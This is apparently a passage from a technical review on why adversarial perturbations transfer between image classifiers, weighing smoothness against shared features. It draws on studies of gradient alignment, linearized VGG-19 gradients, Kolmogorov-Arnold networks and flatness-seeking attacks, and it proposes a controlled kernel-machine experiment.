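Suppose the target adds up an image's pixel values $x_j$, and the source adds up $x_j + 0.1\sin(30x_j)$. Their outputs differ by at most 0.1 per pixel, but the source's gradient at each pixel is $1 + 3\cos(30x_j)$, which is negative for about 39% of pixel values if they are spread evenly. An FGSM perturbation from the source moves those pixels the wrong way, so it changes the target's output only 22% as much as the target's own perturbation would. If the attacker averages the source's gradient over one full period of the sine,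 a range of about 0.21 around each pixel value, the sine term's contribution cancels and the perturbation works as well as the target's own.

Smoothing helps here because both models respond to the same pixels. If the source used only the left half of the image and the target only the right half, smoothing wouldn't make the attack transfer. The linear kernel machine in the four-point version of Tramèr and colleagues' task was as smooth as a model can be, yet its attack didn't fool the quadratic machine. So smoothness may explain why some sources work better than others, but it can't explain transfer unless the models also agree to some extent.

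### Three quantities that affect transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the target's loss on the perturbed input. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the input gradients of the source's and the target's loss. With a Euclidean bound $\epsilon$, the source's best first-order perturbation is $\epsilon g_S/\|g_S\|$, and it raises the target's loss by about

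$$\epsilon\,\|g_T\|\,\cos(g_S, g_T)$$

The size of the target's input gradient, $\|g_T\|$, limits what any attack can achieve. The source's attack achieves a fraction of that limit equal to the gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the source's and target's input gradients. The size of the source's gradient cancels out.

This formula omits the variability of the source's loss, which is the variance of the loss at a given point across sources trained on different samples of data. This variability matters because an attack with many steps can end at a local maximum that exists in only one source.

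Demontis and colleagues tested these quantities on MNIST 8s and 9s. Their sources included linear classifiers, small neural networks and kernel machines (support vector machines with the kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$). They trained each type with both strong and weak regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its data. For every type, adversarial examples from the strongly regularized source transferred better on average. Examples from sources with less variable losses also generally transferred better. Experiments on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

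The source and target models learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, so transfer between them didn't depend on shared training images. The wide-network experiment of Tsilivis and Kempe didn't rule out such dependence. The advantage of strong regularization remained when the sources learned from only a fifth of their images.

Alignment was significantly correlated with how much damage the transferred attack did compared with an attack made directly on the target. It is also the only one of the three quantities that is comparable across types of model. For example, weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest input gradients but wasn't the easiest model to fool.

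Alignment measures whether two models respond to the same changes in the input, so it isn't a rival to shared features as an explanation. Demontis and colleagues report that strongly regularized sources had more stable gradients, which aligned better with those of the targets. In the ripple example, smoothing the source raises the cosine from 0.43 to 1, although both models use the same pixels throughout. A low cosine can therefore mean either that the models use different features or that one of them has a rough gradient.

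Simple sources did not have this advantage in attacks on training data. The best sources for those attacks were generally regularized about as much as the target, and for support vector machines, a more variable loss was even associated with better transfer.

### Removing nonlinear units from a VGG-19

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized early on that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave much like linear models trained on the same data. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this by making a source model more linear. They took a VGG-19 with 93.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, removed all the ReLUs from its last two blocks, and fine-tuned the modified network. They also tried leaving the original network intact and ignoring those ReLUs only when computing the gradient.

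The table gives the average success rate against a wide ResNet, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, with $\epsilon = 0.03$.

| Source of the gradient | One-step FGSM | Repeated FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| ReLUs removed, no fine-tuning | 29.0% | 76.4% |
| ReLUs removed, best fine-tuning epoch | 56.2% | 91.5% |
| Original VGG-19, ReLUs ignored in the gradient | 57.1% | 91.2% |

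Without fine-tuning, the one-step attack became weaker. Removing the ReLUs had damaged the network's accuracy, and Guo and colleagues note that an inaccurate source has gradients unlike the target's. The third row is optimistic because they chose the best epoch by its results on the targets. Transfer peaked just after they cut the learning rate, around epoch 80, and then declined.

In the last row, the source has exactly the same weights as the original network, and therefore the same learned features, yet the repeated attack succeeds 27 points more often. So the same pair of networks can give very different transfer rates depending on how the attacker computes the gradient, which makes a single rate a poor measure of how much two networks share.

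This doesn't prove that smoothness caused the improvement. Ignoring a ReLU lets the gradient pass through units that are switched off for the image, which changes how much weight the attack gives to each of the network's features. Some of the added signal may come from features that the target model uses.

### Linear in the inputs or in the parameters

The modified VGG-19 is more linear in its inputs. Tangent-kernel linearization makes a network linear in its parameters, which is a different property. Two models with one input $x$ and one weight $w$ show the difference:

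| Model | As a function of $x$ | As a function of $w$ | After linearizing around $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^3x$ | linear | nonlinear | $(3w-2)x$ |
| $w\sin(30x)$ | nonlinear | linear | $w\sin(30x)$ |

Linearization doesn't change the second model at all. Its input gradient still reverses direction every time $x$ changes by about 0.1.

A linearized or centered ResNet can also be highly nonlinear in its inputs. A centered network may even be less smooth than the original network, because its output can jump when a ReLU switches on or off. The VGG-19 result therefore doesn't give us a reason to expect attacks from such networks to transfer well, so the poor transfer from centered networks is not evidence against Goodfellow's hypothesis.

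The infinite-width kernel could still have a smoother gradient than a single finite network because it gives the average prediction over random initializations, which leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from one network's starting weights. The very wide networks in Tsilivis and Kempe's experiment were already close to this average. One could test whether the averaging matters by attacking narrower networks with examples made from the kernel and examples made from a separately trained network of the same width as the targets.

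### Steep loss surfaces in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks replace the fixed weights of an ordinary network with learnable one-dimensional functions, built from components such as splines or sine waves. In *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that attacks transferred poorly between different versions of these networks. They plotted the loss around a randomly chosen adversarial example. The surface was steepest for Fourier-KAN, the version built from waves, and slightly less steep for RBF-KAN and Fast-KAN.

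The study's average success rates include each source model's attack on itself, which nearly always succeeds. The averages below cover only the six targets that were not also sources, using a repeated FGSM attack with momentum and $\epsilon = 32/255$.

| Source | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier-KAN | 6.7% | 29.9% |
| Fast-KAN | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| RBF-KAN | 18.3% | 59.5% |

On MNIST, the steepest source model transferred worst, as the smoothness account predicts. But on Fashion-MNIST, Fast-KAN did no better than Fourier-KAN. The link between steepness and transfer is only suggestive, because there are so few source models and the plots show single examples.

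Comparing the two directions of transfer is more informative, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both. On MNIST, attacks from Fourier-KAN fooled RBF-KAN on 7.7% of images, while attacks from RBF-KAN fooled Fourier-KAN on 57.0%. Gradient alignment on the clean images can't explain this gap. A steep model could be a poor source because its gradient is unstable, and an easy target because its gradient is large.

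In the study, adding the gradient of a small ordinary network to the source model's gradient improved transfer. This smoothed the loss surface, but the added network may also have contributed features of its own. When the added network had just one layer, transfer was very poor, which the study attributes to that network's limited ability to fit the data.

### Flat regions that mislead the attacker

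An attacker can also leave the source model unchanged and look for perturbed images around which the model's loss is flat. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) and its successors take this approach. That paper and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both report better transfer, and both list the lack of a theory connecting transfer to flatness as a limitation.

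Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, warn that such a search can end on a small plateau surrounded by steep loss, where the attack overfits the source. If $L$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds, they define two measures of flatness within a radius $\xi$:

$$\Psi_0(x) = \max_{x'}\left(L(x') - L(x)\right), \qquad \Psi_1(x) = \xi\,\max_{x'}\|\nabla L(x')\|_2$$

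Small values mean a flat region. The earlier attacks used one measure or the other, and the new attack combines them.

If the neighborhood is a Euclidean ball, however, $\Psi_0$ cannot exceed $\Psi_1$, because the loss can't change by more than the distance moved times the steepest gradient. A region with a small $\Psi_1$ is therefore flat everywhere within radius $\xi$. A deceptive plateau can mislead an attack only if the attack checks too few nearby points or the steep part lies beyond that radius.

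The accompanying theorem limits the target's average loss near the perturbed image to at most

$$L_{\text{source}} + \text{flatness} + \text{discrepancy}$$

The discrepancy is the largest difference between the source's and target's losses in the neighborhood, and finding a flatter region does not necessarily reduce it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also proves a bound that includes both flatness and the discrepancy between models. Even the theory in favor of flatness therefore depends on the two models being alike.

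Transfer depends heavily on the target model. With $\epsilon = 16/255$, the combined attack on an Inception-v3 fooled an Inception-v4 on 95.2% of images but a ViT-B/16 transformer on 56.7%. The perturbed images were the same for both targets, so the flatness of the source's loss can't explain the gap. The transformer may be harder to fool in general or may share less with the source.

### Smoother sources that transfer worse

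Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured smoothness and gradient similarity separately in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. They defined smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A small eigenvalue means the gradient changes slowly as the input changes.

As a source's adversarial training got stronger, the source kept getting smoother, but its gradients became less similar to those of standard targets. Transfer improved at first and then declined. This may be why Awad and colleagues' weakly robust sources did well against standard targets while the more robust sources in other studies did not.

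Label smoothing, which trains a network toward less certain labels, also made source models smoother, but it lowered gradient similarity and worsened transfer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that similarity falls because adversarial training and data augmentation change the distribution of the training data. This fits the idea that networks trained on different data learn different features, although we can't tell from lower similarity which features changed.

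### Can smoothness and shared features be told apart?

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, came close to a direct test. Attacks often transfer better when the source's training stops early. One common explanation is that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. To check this, Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on the robust and non-robust CIFAR-10 datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. Transfer from both kinds of source to ordinary networks peaked around epoch 50 and again around epoch 100, then declined. Attacks from an ordinary source also transferred best at about the same epoch whether the target was trained on robust or non-robust data.

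Both peaks came just after cuts in the learning rate, and when the researchers moved the cut to a different epoch, the peak moved with it. The loss also became less sensitive to changes in the weights at these points. Training that directly reduces this sensitivity improved transfer by up to 28.8 points over early stopping. However, low sensitivity to the weights is different from smoothness in the inputs, and Zhang and colleagues found only a marginal and unstable link between the two.

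These results count against the simple account in which networks learn robust features first. But Gubri and colleagues also conclude that early representations are more similar to the targets' representations, because they use transfer as a measure of similarity. That inference is unsafe if flatness alone can change transfer.

None of these studies compared sources that were equally smooth but had learned different features. Kernel machines would allow an exact comparison. Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors in pixel space, and suppose we remove the components along both from every image. We then make two training sets from the resulting images. In set A, we add a faint pattern $sy\,p$ to each image with label $y$, where $s$ is small. In set B, we add $sy\,q$ instead.

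Swapping $p$ and $q$ turns A into B without changing any lengths or angles. The kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network depends only on these, so the same swap turns one kernel machine into the other. On test images that contain both patterns, the two machines are equally accurate, equally smooth, and equally vulnerable to attacks with a Euclidean bound. The target would be a wide network trained on other images containing $p$.

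Both sources should transfer equally well if only smoothness matters, but the source trained on A should do better if shared features matter. For example, suppose every model's gradient has two parts of length 1, a common part from ordinary image content and a part along the pattern that model learned. The cosine with the target's gradient is 1 for the source trained on A and 0.5 for the source trained on B. One could also make the first source less smooth, perhaps by adding label noise, until it transferred no better than the second. This would show how much loss of smoothness cancels the benefit of one shared feature.

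The match can't be exact for ResNets, because convolutions don't treat all directions in pixel space alike. Researchers could instead train ResNets on the ordinary, robust and non-robust datasets, penalizing large input gradients until the source models were about equally smooth. They would also have to match how often attacks fool the source models themselves.

The penalty might change which features the networks learn. A useful check would be to average the unchanged networks' gradients over slightly noisy copies of each image. Averaging smooths out ripples but preserves a fragile linear feature such as $5x_2$ in the earlier four-point example. If the same sources transferred best under both methods, differences in smoothness would be unlikely to explain their advantage.
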